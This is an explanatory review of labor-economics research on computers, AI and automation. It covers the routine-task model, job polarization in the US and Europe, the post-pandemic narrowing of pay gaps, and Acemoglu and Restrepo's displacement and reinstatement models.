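Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

R is routine work done by people, C is routine work done by computers, and N is non-routine work. β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on non-routine work. Because R and C are perfect substitutes, employers will not pay a person more for a unit of routine work than a computer would cost. When the price of computers falls by 1 percent, so does pay for routine work, and pay for non-routine work rises by 1/β percent relative to routine pay.

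If β is 0.5 and the price of computing halves, pay per unit of routine work also halves. Businesses then use four times as much routine work for every unit of non-routine work, which doubles the pay for non-routine work. Some people switch to non-routine tasks. The economy uses more routine work than before, but computers do all of the extra work and some of what people used to do.

Better technology raises everyone's pay in the canonical model, but in the task model it can make people whose main skill is routine work poorer. The task model therefore has a better chance of explaining why pay fell for men without degrees. But its equation leaves out non-routine manual work, such as cleaning, which the economists thought computers barely affected. It also assumes that computers get cheaper without becoming able to do new kinds of task. Because the model assumes which tasks computers can do,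 even a very good fit to the data could not show that this division of work between people and machines would last.

### Measuring tasks

Autor and colleagues tested the model using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which government examiners rated more than 12,000 occupations based on workplace visits. They chose one rating to measure each kind of task and combined the ratings with employment data from 1960 to 1998. The table shows how the average score changed after 1970, in percentile points of the 1960 distribution.

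| Kind of task | Rating | Change, 1970–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematics required | +6.8 |
| Non-routine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Non-routine manual | Eye-hand-foot coordination | −4.9 |

Routine cognitive and routine manual work had both been growing in the 1960s. From the 1970s on, the shift toward non-routine cognitive tasks was largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. Those industries showed no such pattern in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that they were continuing an older trend. Tasks also changed among workers with the same education, so the shift did not come only from employers hiring more graduates.

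If computers replace routine work, industries that did a lot of it in 1960 should have bought more computers later, and they did. For an industry whose routine share was 10 percentage points higher than another's in 1960, the model predicts that the share of workers using computers in 1997 would be about 13 points higher. But the routine share explained only 10 percent of the variation in computer adoption, so other factors mattered far more.

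The ratings are rough measures. Finger dexterity, for example, is an odd measure of routine work, since surgeons need it too. When the economists tried broader combinations of ratings, most results held, but the decline in routine cognitive work was clearly related to computers only in the 1990s.

They had less success in estimating how much computers had contributed to the demand for graduates. They estimated how many more graduates the changes in tasks would require, then compared this with the growth in demand implied by the canonical model. In their abstract, they say the task model can explain 60 percent of that growth between 1970 and 1998. When they count just the changes linked to computers, shifts of employment between occupations account for only 20 to 25 percent. Adding changes within occupations brings the figure for the 1980s and 1990s to between 60 and 90 percent.

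These higher figures are doubtful. The changes in tasks that the economists attribute to computers would have raised graduates' share of employment by 3.7 percentage points per decade after 1980, but all the changes in tasks they observed would have raised it by only 2.5. Other forces may have worked in the opposite direction, or the estimate may be too high. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane 2001), a draft from two years earlier, put the share attributed to computers at 30 to 40 percent. The economists called the published calculation illustrative. The evidence that computers changed what people did at work is much stronger than the evidence for any of these percentages.

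### The boundary as a forecast

Autor and colleagues limited their claims to what computers could do in 2003. They wrote that creative and complex tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization," and that very few technologies could "draw inferences from models, solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments." In a footnote, they mentioned neural networks, which learn patterns from data, but said they had played little part in the computer revolution.

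Levy and Murnane, two of the three economists, soon went further in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They expected computers to keep improving but thought the boundary would continue to "move in the same direction." Well-paid work would increasingly consist of expert thinking (solving problems that have no routine solution) and complex communication (such as persuading and explaining). One of the book's main examples was a mechanic diagnosing a baffling fault in a car. In the MIT News article *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*, Levy described handling non-routine tasks as an irreplaceably human kind of intelligence.

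Driving was another of their examples. They wrote that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that a driver follows. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, quote this passage and note Google's October 2010 announcement that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee later wrote that the 2004 book was, when it appeared, "by far the best research and thinking on this topic", in a passage reproduced in the online index *Frank Levy and Richard Murnane*. But they added that people had not always stayed ahead of computers in the areas the book described as safe.

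In 2003, Autor and colleagues listed reading the handwriting on a personal check as a non-routine task, but that example was out of date. In 1998, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and his colleagues described a neural network system that was already reading several million checks a day for banks.

Machines took longer to do the other tasks on the list. In April 2018 American regulators authorized a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. In March 2023 OpenAI's language model GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, which includes legal essays. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had some personal information about its opponents. Frey and Osborne had forecast in 2013 that legal writing and truck driving would soon be automated but persuasion would not.

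Each of these dates marks when a machine could do some version of a task, which can be years before many employers use it. Detecting one eye disease is only a small part of a doctor's diagnostic work, and passing an exam is not the same as handling a client's case. Driving is another example of the delay. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Google's sister company Waymo was offering driverless rides in 14 cities by September 2026, nearly sixteen years after the Prius announcement. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed about 51,000 rides a day that month in California alone. Almost half the miles its cars now drive there are without a passenger. Driverless city rides are therefore a commercial service, but people still do most of the driving that Americans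 pay for.

### Learning from examples

The tacit-knowledge argument assumes that someone has to state the rules of a task before a machine can do it, which is not true of machine learning. Autor's example of a task whose rules are hard to state is recognizing a chair. A rule that requires four legs and a back excludes stools, while a rule that accepts anything a person could sit on includes tables.

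A learning system starts with many pictures that people have labeled. It predicts what each picture shows, and whenever a prediction is wrong, the training program slightly adjusts the numerical weights that produced it. After enough corrections, the system can classify pictures it has never seen. Nobody has written a definition of a chair, and usually nobody can work one out from the weights afterward. Autor calls this "Polanyi's revenge" because the tacit knowledge is now in the computer, and people cannot get an explanation of it out.

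Polanyi was right that people cannot explain much of what they do. If nobody can state the rules for a task, programmers cannot write instructions for it, but a machine might still learn it, just as people learn to ride a bicycle without being told the rules. In 2003 that possibility hardly mattered at work, because almost all business software followed written instructions.

Whether a task is routine is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do it. *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (Özgul, Fregin and colleagues, 2024) combined records of about three million German workers with a measure of exposure to technology based on comparing job descriptions with patents. Middle earners' jobs were the most exposed to ordinary software, as the task model implies. Exposure to AI rose with pay and was higher for non-routine analytical tasks than for routine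 ones. Manual tasks were less exposed. However, patents show what inventors were working on, and employers may not have been using those inventions.

### What AI can do in late 2026

Autor and colleagues thought computers would assist analytic work but not replace it, and they measured that work by the mathematics a job required. In July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. It also writes and corrects software, often working for hours without help. Mathematics and software suit machine learning because a computer can check many of the answers automatically, so a system can practice on a huge number of problems. Work with no clear right answer, such as deciding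 which product a company should develop, is harder to practice this way.

Physical work is the main area where the old boundary still holds. In 2004 Levy and Murnane noted that computers had played good chess for forty years, but that crossing a crowded room to pick an apple from a bowl was an unsolved problem. Robots have improved a great deal since, but they still lack the general dexterity people use to clean a room or help someone get dressed.

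Autor expected this gap to last. In 2022 he argued that AI improves mainly with more data and computing power, while service work requires cheap robots that can operate in unpredictable places. Low wages also make replacing people less worthwhile, and in jobs such as caregiving, customers are partly paying for human attention. He made an exception for work that one company does on a very large scale, such as packing orders in Amazon's warehouses.

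Legal and safety risks can also keep people in jobs that AI could do. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four AI models rate 2,087 work activities by how well AI could do them and how much harm a mistake could cause. By their measure, data scientists were highly exposed, while skilled trades and care work were protected. On a sample of activities where the models disagreed about the danger, experts in management and law rated the risk higher than the models did, which may help explain why companies are slow to adopt AI. But the overall results are weak evidence, because the models were small and dated from 2024, and the method gives a score of zero to any activity in which a mistake could injure or kill someone, including driving, which Waymo already automates.

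### What survives of the task model

The model was right about the technology businesses were using at the time, which is the best argument in its favor. For several decades, computers replaced people mainly in rule-based work, and the model helped explain why employment shifted away from middle-paid occupations. A forecast that holds for decades is useful to someone choosing a career, even if it eventually fails.

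Autor himself has also revised the model. He still holds that jobs consist of tasks, but he says AI "overturns" the claim that computers can do only routine ones. In 2022 he found it harder to say what AI could not do than what it could. But he offered a new list of human strengths, including creativity, judgment, forming hypotheses and emotional intelligence, and assumed that artificial general intelligence was still decades away.

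Much of this list already looks less secure, since proving new theorems takes creativity and good hypotheses. But Autor claimed only that people would keep a comparative advantage in these tasks. This can be true even if AI is better at all of them, as long as its lead is larger in other tasks. Suppose an AI system can do ten times as much bookkeeping as a person in an hour but only twice as much counseling. If computing time is scarce, it makes sense to use the AI for bookkeeping and leave some of the counseling to people. The revised claim is therefore much harder to refute than the claim that computers cannot diagnose an illness or drive a car.

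The task model has become less useful for forecasting. The 2003 version specified which tasks computers would take over and why, so later events could prove it wrong. The economist Timothy Bresnahan has argued that the task model is irrelevant to AI and may never have been relevant. Autor disagrees, but concedes that the model now makes fewer clear predictions. Researchers who study AI mostly rely on patents or on experts' ratings of which tasks it can do, and these go out of date as AI improves.

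## Job polarization

If computers take over routine tasks, employment should fall most in jobs that consist mainly of those tasks. Many of these jobs, such as bookkeeping and skilled factory work, are in the middle of the pay range. Economists therefore looked for job polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid occupations gain shares of employment while middle-paid occupations lose them. The middle-paid share shrank for decades in the United States and Western Europe. Growth in low-paid occupations was smaller and less widespread. It has since stopped in the United States, and it seldom came with better pay.

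### Ranking occupations by pay

Goos and Manning (2004), in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, were among the first to look for the pattern. They began with the American task ratings that Autor, Levy and Murnane had used, and checked where each kind of task fell in the pay range. In the middle-paid third, 63 percent of workers were in occupations with above-average amounts of routine cognitive work, more than in either of the other thirds. In the lowest-paid third, 17 percent of workers were in occupations that needed above-average analytical skills, compared with 88 percent in the highest-paid third. Non-routine manual work was most common in the lowest-paid third.

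If technology simply favors skilled workers, as the theory of skill-biased technical change holds, employment should grow faster in better-paid occupations. If computers replace routine work, as the task model holds, employment should grow slowest in middle-paid occupations and faster in both low-paid and high-paid ones.

To see which prediction fit Britain, Goos and Manning ranked about 370 occupations by their median wage in 1979 and divided them into ten groups, each with a tenth of that year's workers. They followed each group's share of employment to 1999, keeping every occupation in its original group even if its pay changed. The two highest-paid groups grew a great deal, the lowest-paid group grew somewhat, and the middle shrank. Three of the ten fastest-growing occupations were low-paid: care assistants, educational assistants and hospital ward assistants. The biggest losses were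 in middle-paid factory jobs. The pattern was much the same when they counted hours instead of people, looked at men and women separately, or ranked occupations by their pay at the end of the period.

The British results also suggest why employers paid more for education while many workers said they were overqualified. Workers' schooling rose even in the worst jobs. Goos and Manning thought the growing number of good jobs had raised the reward for education, while the shortage of middling jobs had pushed some educated people into bad ones. But employers may also have needed more skill in the bad jobs than before, and the evidence on that was mixed.

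In *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market*, Autor, Katz and Kearney (2006) found in census data that employment in the 1980s grew faster the better an occupation paid, as skill-biased technical change implies. In the 1990s, it grew faster in the lowest-paid and highest-paid occupations than in the middle. This change seemed to match the change in wages, as pay at the bottom had stopped falling behind pay in the middle.

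### How general was the pattern in Europe?

Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011), in *Explaining Job Polarization*, extended the search to 16 European countries. They ranked 21 broad occupations by average pay across Europe in 1993 and divided them into the four lowest-paid, the nine in the middle and the eight highest-paid. The table shows the percentage-point change in each group's share of hours worked between 1993 and 2006 for some of the countries.

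| | Lowest-paid | Middle | Highest-paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 countries | +1.6 | −7.8 | +6.2 |
| United Kingdom | +5.8 | −10.3 | +4.6 |
| Germany | +3.0 | −8.7 | +5.7 |
| Finland | +6.7 | −6.5 | −0.1 |
| France | −0.7 | −12.1 | +12.8 |
| Italy | −8.2 | −9.1 | +17.3 |

The middle-paid group's share of employment fell in all 16 countries, but the shares of both the lowest-paid and highest-paid groups grew in only eight. In Austria, Denmark, France, Italy and Luxembourg, the lowest-paid group's share also fell, so employment shifted toward higher-paid jobs instead of toward both ends. In Finland, Ireland and Portugal, the highest-paid group's share fell slightly. Goos and colleagues called polarization pervasive because the lowest-paid group did better than the middle in every country. That is a weak standard in Italy, where the lowest-paid group's share fell by 8.2 percentage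 points and the middle's by 9.1.

The average also gives Luxembourg as much weight as Germany. When the three economists pooled workers from all the countries, the lowest-paid occupations gained only about 1.1 points. Among these, personal services and cleaning grew while shop work shrank. The sociologist Enrique Fernández-Macías reached a similar conclusion in 2012, finding polarization in some European countries and a general upgrading of jobs in others. The evidence that middle-paid work shrank is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the lowest-paid work grew.

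Goos and colleagues also estimated how much of the change came from technology and how much from offshoring, the movement of work to other countries. They allowed for an effect that works against polarization. When computers make a routine-heavy industry's products cheaper, customers buy more of them, and the industry hires more people of every kind. Technology had a much larger effect than offshoring. Together they explained 5.7 points of the 7.8-point fall in the middle and 5.0 of the 6.2 points gained at the top, but only 0.6 of the 1.6 points gained at the bottom.

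### Why low-paid services grew

Computers had little direct effect on cleaning or caring for people, so the task model alone could not explain why these jobs grew. Goos and Manning used an explanation from the economist William Baumol. When factories become more productive and hairdressers do not, a country that wants the same mix of manufactured goods and haircuts needs a larger share of its workers to be hairdressers.

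David Autor and David Dorn developed this idea for the United States in 2013. In their model, computers replace people in producing goods but not in providing services such as restaurant meals, cleaning and home care. Goods become cheaper, but people don't readily substitute them for services. Spending on services therefore rises, and less-educated workers move from routine jobs into service jobs. Between 1980 and 2005, the share of less-educated workers' hours spent in service occupations grew from about 13 to 20 percent.

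Autor and Dorn tested the model by comparing local areas. Places with a lot of routine work in 1980 adopted computers faster afterward, and more of their less-educated workers moved into service jobs. Like the comparison of places exposed to Chinese imports, this is better evidence than a national trend. It supports the claim that computers moved people into services, but the number who moved was modest. In *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013) report that service occupations, excluding police and other public safety jobs, made up less than 13 percent of American employment in 2007, up only 2.1 percentage points from 1979.

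### More jobs need not mean better pay

In the task model, low-paid jobs can grow faster than middle-paid ones without their pay catching up, because people who lose routine jobs may move into low-paid work and hold down wages there.

Suppose a town has 100 office clerks earning $20 an hour and 100 cleaners earning $14. Software replaces 30 of the clerks, and all 30 look for cleaning work. A pay agreement keeps the remaining clerks at $20. Employers will hire 10 more cleaners for each $1 drop in the hourly wage, so the town ends up with 130 cleaners earning $11.

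Now suppose the software also makes the town's professionals richer, so they want to hire 50 more cleaners at any given wage. The same 30 clerks become cleaners, but this time the cleaners' wage rises to $16. Employment changes in the same way in both cases, but pay moves in opposite directions.

Goos and Manning found that wages in Britain grew faster in better-paid jobs, so low-paid jobs lost ground even to the middling jobs that were disappearing. They recognized that this was a problem for the task model. If employers wanted more care assistants and fewer clerks, care assistants' pay should have risen relative to clerks' pay.

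Crowding can explain the British result only if something holds clerks' pay up, as the pay agreement does in the example. Otherwise, clerks' pay would fall as employers needed fewer clerks, and might fall further than cleaners' pay. Another possibility is that the remaining clerks were doing harder work, like the American accounting clerks whose pay rose while their numbers fell.

Job polarization can also widen pay gaps without changing what any job pays. Goos and Manning reweighted the British workforce of 1976 by how much each person's occupation had grown by 1995, leaving everyone's pay as it was. This put more people at both ends of the pay scale, which alone produced 33 percent of the actual rise in the log of the 50/10 ratio and 54 percent of the rise in the log of the 90/50 ratio. When they also let each occupation's median pay change, the figures rose to 51 and 79 percent. Polarization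 accounted for a good part of Britain's growing inequality, but much of the rest came from changes in relative pay that the task model had not predicted.

### The American decade that fit

The case that the task model explains American wages depends heavily on evidence from the 1990s. In that decade, low-paid occupations gained employment and pay at the bottom rose relative to pay in the middle, as we would expect if demand for low-paid work was growing.

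The 1980s and 2000s do not fit as well. Mishel and colleagues used the Current Population Survey, which shows low-paid occupations gaining employment in the 1980s too, though census data show no such gain. But pay at the bottom fell sharply in that decade. In the 2000s low-paid occupations grew again, and their relative pay fell again. Across all occupations, Mishel and colleagues found little or no connection between changes in an occupation's share of employment over a decade and changes in its pay.

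In low-paid service occupations, employment and pay grew at different times. Essentially all the pay growth came in the second half of the 1990s, when the occupations' share of employment was flat. Most of the employment growth came in the 2000s, when their pay was falling. Autor and Dorn had pointed out that both employment and pay rose between 1980 and 2005, which suggests growing demand, but comparing only the first and last years hides this difference in timing.

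Crowding could explain why employment rose and pay fell in the 2000s. But if growing demand can explain rising pay and crowding can explain falling pay, wage data cannot easily prove the model wrong unless economists specify in advance which effect will be larger. Low unemployment is also a plausible explanation for pay in the late 1990s, the period that fits the model best.

### Did the middle start shrinking before computers?

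Mishel and colleagues found that middle-paid occupations had been losing employment since at least 1950, mostly to better-paid ones. Wage inequality began to grow only at the end of the 1970s, so they thought a steady decline in middle-paid jobs was unlikely to have caused it. The decline was also too smooth to explain the rise and fall of the 50/10 ratio.

In a related argument from 2018, Zsófia Bárány and Christian Siegel dated polarization to the 1950s, long before most offices had computers, and attributed it to the shift of employment from manufacturing to services. In their model, factories need fewer people as they become more productive, and middle-paid workers lose ground because many of them work in factories.

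This is good evidence that computers did not start the decline, but they may still have prolonged it. Routine work began to shrink only after 1970, and Autor, Levy and Murnane had linked the change in tasks to computer adoption. Goos and Manning's figures are also hard to explain by the growth of services alone. Service industries employ many clerks, so their growth should have raised the share of clerks in British employment, but a large decline in routine clerical work within industries held that share down.

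Althobaiti, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2022) measured polarization in a different sense, by comparing the job descriptions in five editions of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* published between 1939 and 1991. They found that the tasks of mainly physical jobs and mainly cognitive jobs grew steadily less alike, which would make it harder to move from one kind to the other. They did not count workers or measure pay, so their study can't show that middle-paid jobs were shrinking. But the gradual change is further reason to doubt that the computer began a new era in the labor market.

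### Occupations or individual workers?

The U-shaped curve is a smoothed line through hundreds of occupations, and it fits badly. Mishel and colleagues found that occupations with similar pay grew at very different rates, and that the fit worsened from the 1980s to the 1990s and again in the 2000s. For the 2000s they found no U shape, because low-paid occupations grew while middle- and high-paid ones were flat.

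The poor fit is less damaging to the task model than it looks, because employment in the model depends on how routine a job is, and pay is only a rough guide to that. When Goos and colleagues measured tasks directly in Europe, they found that, within the same industry, demand grew over 1 percent a year faster for occupations with substantially more non-routine work. The poor fit is a bigger problem for explanations of wage inequality based on job polarization, which depend on where the jobs are in the pay range.

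Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn objected in 2019 to classifying workers by the average pay of their occupation at all. This research counts an unusually well-paid cook as a low-paid worker because most cooks earn little. Hunt and Nunn instead sorted Americans into fixed bands by their own inflation-adjusted hourly pay from 1973 onward. The share of workers in the middle shrank and the share at the top grew strongly, but the share at the bottom fell slightly. They also traced much of the apparent growth of low-paid occupations before 2002 to changes in how official statistics classify jobs.

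If every cook gets a raise, their method counts fewer cooks in the lowest pay band, although the country has as many cooks as before. That change belongs in a study of whether people are better paid, but not in a study of which jobs computers are eliminating. The problem with job classifications is more serious for the claim that technology changed the mix of jobs, because it affects the employment counts themselves.

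Goos and Manning had tried to address the problem of averages for Britain. They spread each occupation's growth across the pay range according to where its workers ranked in 1976, so growth in an occupation with varied pay counted partly at the bottom and partly higher up. The result was still U-shaped, with predicted employment rising below the 11th percentile and above the 86th between 1976 and 1995, and falling through most of the range between. However, their method assumes that the pattern of pay within each occupation stays the same, while Hunt and Nunn's method does not.

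Economists also disagree about how much inequality is between occupations. Acemoglu and Autor reported that occupation had come to predict pay much better in the United States. Mishel and colleagues found that it had not, and that a large and growing share of the increase in inequality occurred within detailed occupations. In Britain, Goos and Manning found that occupation, industry, age and sex accounted for almost two-thirds of the variation in pay, and that the remaining, unexplained differences accounted for only a third of the rise in inequality. The results depend heavily on the country and the controls used. If Mishel and colleagues are right about the United States, even a complete explanation of which jobs grew would leave much of the rise in inequality there unexplained.

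### The end of polarization in the United States

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, followed the American data to 2022 and found that polarization had ended. Unlike Mishel and colleagues, who had compared occupations in finer detail, they used three broad pay groups and found strong polarization between 2000 and 2010. It was much weaker between 2010 and 2016. From 2016 to 2022, the employment shares of low-paid and middle-paid occupations each fell by about 2 percentage points, while the share of high-paid occupations rose by slightly more than 4. This looks like the upgrading that the older theory of skill-biased technical change predicted.

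The pandemic explains some of the fall in low-paid service work, since restaurants and personal services lost many jobs in 2020 and had only partly recovered by 2024. But low-paid services had already stopped growing in the early 2010s. By 2024, apart from health support jobs such as home care, employment in these occupations was back to about where it had been twenty years earlier.

Retail sales jobs also fell, from 7.5 percent of employment in 2013 to 5.7 percent in 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs in a decade when the economy added more than 19 million. Deming and colleagues think the likely reason was online shopping, helped by software that predicts what customers will buy and where to stock it. In Goos and Manning's earlier British data, shop assistants and checkout operators had added the most jobs of any of the lowest-paid occupations.

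At the top, jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024. About 60 percent of that growth was in computer occupations such as software development. Jobs in the middle continued to decline much as before. Secretarial and administrative jobs, and back-office jobs such as billing, have each lost more than half their share of employment since 1990.

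The task model still describes the decline of office work, but its account of low-paid services holds only until about 2010, when people stopped moving into those jobs. The model did not predict this change. Deming and colleagues attribute it mainly to rising wages for low-paid work and a shortage of workers, with technology at most an indirect cause.

### Rising pay at the bottom after 2020

The shortage of workers became much worse as the economy reopened after the first wave of the pandemic. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, found that low-paid workers' wages then rose so much faster than other people's that the whole wage distribution narrowed. The college wage premium also fell. They estimated that this change undid about a third of the previous four decades' growth in the log wage gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Another version of the paper put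 it at about a quarter.

They attribute much of the change to competition between employers, which reduced employers' power to hold pay down. After the pandemic, young workers without a college education became more likely to quit low-paid jobs, and the wage gains went largely to people who changed employers. Many moved to better-paying firms, which may also have been more productive.

This evidence fits competition better than a general rise in demand for low-paid work, which would have raised pay for everyone in such jobs, not mainly for people who changed jobs. But *Unexpected Compression*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Autor, mentions that long COVID may have reduced the number of people able to work. It also suggests that office workers may have received part of their raise as permission to work from home, which wage data leave out. If so, the gap in what jobs are worth to workers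 narrowed less than the gap in pay.

In *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, Dube extended the figures to November 2025 and found that low-paid workers had kept most of their gains relative to other workers. Changes in who was working did not explain this, since the narrowing of pay gaps was even clearer when he held age, education and sex constant. But pay at the 10th percentile barely grew in 2025 after inflation, and Dube warned that workers at the bottom would be the most likely to lose their gains if unemployment rose.

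## Automation that displaces workers and new tasks that reinstate them

The task model of 2003 divided a fixed list of tasks between people and computers. Over several decades the list changes, because machines take over old tasks and people start doing new kinds of work, such as programming. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo put both changes into one model in a series of papers beginning in 2018. The model, which Autor calls the automation-reinstatement race, gives the clearest account so far of how new technology could make some workers poorer.

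### How the model works

Making a car takes many tasks, including designing it, buying the parts and welding them together. In the model, companies give each task to a machine or to one of several groups of workers, whichever does it most cheaply. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a single task, so a robot can completely replace a welder at welding even if it can do nothing else in the welder's job.

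Automation happens when a machine becomes able to do a task that used to need a person. Restrepo's research review, *Automation* (2023), describes two opposing effects on pay. The people who did the task have to compete for the tasks that remain (the displacement effect). But the task also gets cheaper, so the economy produces more and employers need more of every other task, including those the displaced workers can still do (the productivity effect). New tasks that need people also raise the demand for labor, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

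Suppose a country produces $100 million of output by doing 100 tasks, each of which earns 1 percent of the total. A thousand workers without degrees do 40 of the tasks, so they earn $40,000 each. Five hundred graduates do 30 tasks and earn $60,000 each, and machines do the other 30. New software then takes over 4 of the 40 tasks. All thousand workers keep working, but they now share 36 percent of output instead of 40 percent. If output stayed the same, their pay would fall to $36,000. Output would have to grow by about 11 percent to bring their pay back to $40,000.

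How much it grows depends on how much cheaper the software is than the people it replaces. The table assumes that companies can buy as many machines as they want at a fixed price, and that neither group of workers takes on the other's tasks.

| Cost saving on the 4 tasks | Growth in output | Pay without a degree | Pay of graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6.6 percent | $38,400 | $64,000 |
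| 30 percent | 8.2 percent | $39,000 | $64,900 |
| 55 percent | 11.2 percent | $40,000 | $66,700 |
| 80 percent | 16.8 percent | $42,000 | $70,100 |

Workers without degrees are better off being replaced by very good software than by software that is only slightly cheaper than they are. The slightly cheaper software takes over just as many tasks but raises productivity little, so it creates little demand for labor in other tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies, and automated telephone menus are a common example.

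Graduates earn 1.67 times as much as other workers in every row, up from 1.5 before automation. The pay gap therefore depends on how many tasks the displaced group lost, and the size of the cost saving determines whether that group ends up poorer. Average pay rises slightly even in the first row, because machines cost the same as before and all the savings go to workers. If machines were scarce, their owners would keep some of the savings, and average pay could fall too.

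New tasks can narrow the pay gap or widen it, depending on who does them. Suppose the software saves 30 percent and four new tasks then appear. If workers without degrees do them, they have 40 of 104 tasks and earn about $41,600, even if output grows no further. If graduates do them, workers without degrees earn about $37,500 and graduates about $70,800.

### Large changes in pay from small gains in productivity

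*Unpacking Skill Bias* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) used this separation between pay gaps and productivity to argue against the canonical model, in which technology widens the gap by making graduates more productive at everything they do. To produce the rise in the college premium between 1963 and 1987, graduates' productivity would have had to grow by 11.3 percent a year. That would have raised productivity across the economy by at least 1.9 percent a year, but it grew by only 1.2 percent. Automation could have produced the same rise in the premium with productivity growth of just 0.54 percent a year, if it cut the cost of each automated task by 30 percent, as industrial robots do.

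The model can also explain why less-educated men's real wages fell, which the canonical model could explain only if technology had gone backward. These are good reasons to prefer the automation model, but they don't show that automation was the cause. The model is compatible with almost any rate of productivity growth if the cost saving from automation is small enough, so slow growth is not evidence against it.

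Acemoglu and Restrepo then looked for the effect in 44 American industries. They counted a fall in the share of an industry's income paid to workers as displacement, and a rise as reinstatement, if changes in wages and the cost of capital did not explain it. Between 1987 and 2016, 10 percent more displacement was associated with an 8 percent rise in an industry's demand for college graduates relative to high-school graduates. Displacement explained about 30 percent of the differences between industries.

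New tasks seem to have favored workers without degrees until about 1987 and graduates after that. From 1947 to 1987, relative demand for graduates grew less in industries with more reinstatement, presumably because people without degrees did much of the new work. After 1987, it grew more in industries with more reinstatement. If that was because graduates did most of the new work, less-educated workers were losing old tasks without getting many of the new ones.

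### Five hundred groups of workers

The best-known estimate comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 article, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*. They divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and whether they were born in the United States. They then tested how well the tasks each group lost to machines explained the change in its pay between 1980 and 2016.

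There is no direct data on how many tasks a group of workers loses to automation, so the economists inferred it from three things: how much of the group's pay came from each industry, how far labor's share of income had fallen in that industry, and how likely the group was to hold routine jobs compared with other workers there. Suppose labor's share fell by 20 percent in furniture making and not at all elsewhere. A group that earned 40 percent of its pay in furniture making, and was 1.5 times as likely as the industry's average worker to hold a routine job there, would have lost an estimated 0.4 × 1.5 × 20 = 12 percent of its tasks.

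Groups that had lost more tasks by this measure had much worse wage growth. Displacement accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the variation in wage changes across the groups, depending on what else the economists held constant. They also ran a fuller simulation, in which displaced workers compete with other workers for tasks and so spread some of the harm to them. In that simulation, automation explained about half of the variation and raised productivity by less than 4 percent over the whole period.

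The 50 to 70 percent refers to differences between groups, but pay also became more unequal among people of the same age, sex, race and education. People therefore overstate the finding when they quote it, as they often do, as automation's share of the growth in inequality. Automation could also explain most of the variation between groups without being the cause of it. On a related question, the 2020 industry study gives a much lower figure. Displacement could account for at most 0.44 percentage points of a 2.4 percent yearly rise in the relative demand for graduates, or less than a fifth.

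### Other reasons why labor's share might fall

The method depends on treating a fall in labor's share of income as a sign of automation, but other changes can lower it too. Suppose a company pays its workers $60 of every $100 it earns. It then buys its only competitor, raises its prices and earns $110 from the goods that used to bring in $100, while still paying its workers $60. Labor's share drops from 60 to about 55 percent, although no machine has replaced anyone. Weaker unions could also lower labor's share by reducing the $60.

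In 2020 Autor and four colleagues argued that much of the fall in the American labor share came from the growth of "superstar" companies, which earn a lot per worker, and not from a fall at the typical company. This also fits Restrepo's model, since companies that automate should grow faster than their competitors, so we can't use this evidence to choose between the two explanations.

Acemoglu and Restrepo anticipated the problem in the 2022 article. The link between displacement and wages held when they controlled for growing market power and the decline of unions. They also found similar results when they used only the part of the fall in labor's share that they could predict from an industry's use of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery. This second test is their best reply because it relies on evidence about actual machines. It doesn't rule out that the industries that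 bought those machines differed in some other way that hurt the same workers.

The assumption that machines take only routine tasks is fairly safe for 1980 to 2016, though it would not be for AI.

The two economists have since revised how the model treats the labor market. The basic version has no unions and no employers with power over wages, so all workers earn what they could earn elsewhere. In a later paper, they let some jobs pay more than that and found that companies had an extra incentive to automate those jobs. They still attributed 52 percent of the growth in inequality between groups to automation, but about a fifth of that amount came from workers losing this extra pay. The revision makes automation and bargaining power harder to separate, as Acemoglu had suspected in 2000. It is too recent to know whether other researchers will confirm it.

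The 2022 estimate has also had little testing on data outside its sample, which ends in 2016. Pay gaps narrowed sharply after 2020 even though companies kept buying software and robots. A tight labor market may have outweighed displacement in those years, or displacement may have slowed.

### Industrial robots

Robots are easier to study than automation in general because an industry association counts them. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007, much as the study of Chinese imports had. They treated an area as more exposed to robots if it specialized in industries that were adopting them quickly. They relied on robot adoption by the same industries in Europe to avoid picking up changes in American demand.

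The first version of *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. The published version (2020) estimates reductions of 0.2 percentage points and 0.42 percent. Before 1990, the areas most exposed to robots had followed a similar path to other areas, which makes it less likely that the estimates simply reflect a decline already under way.

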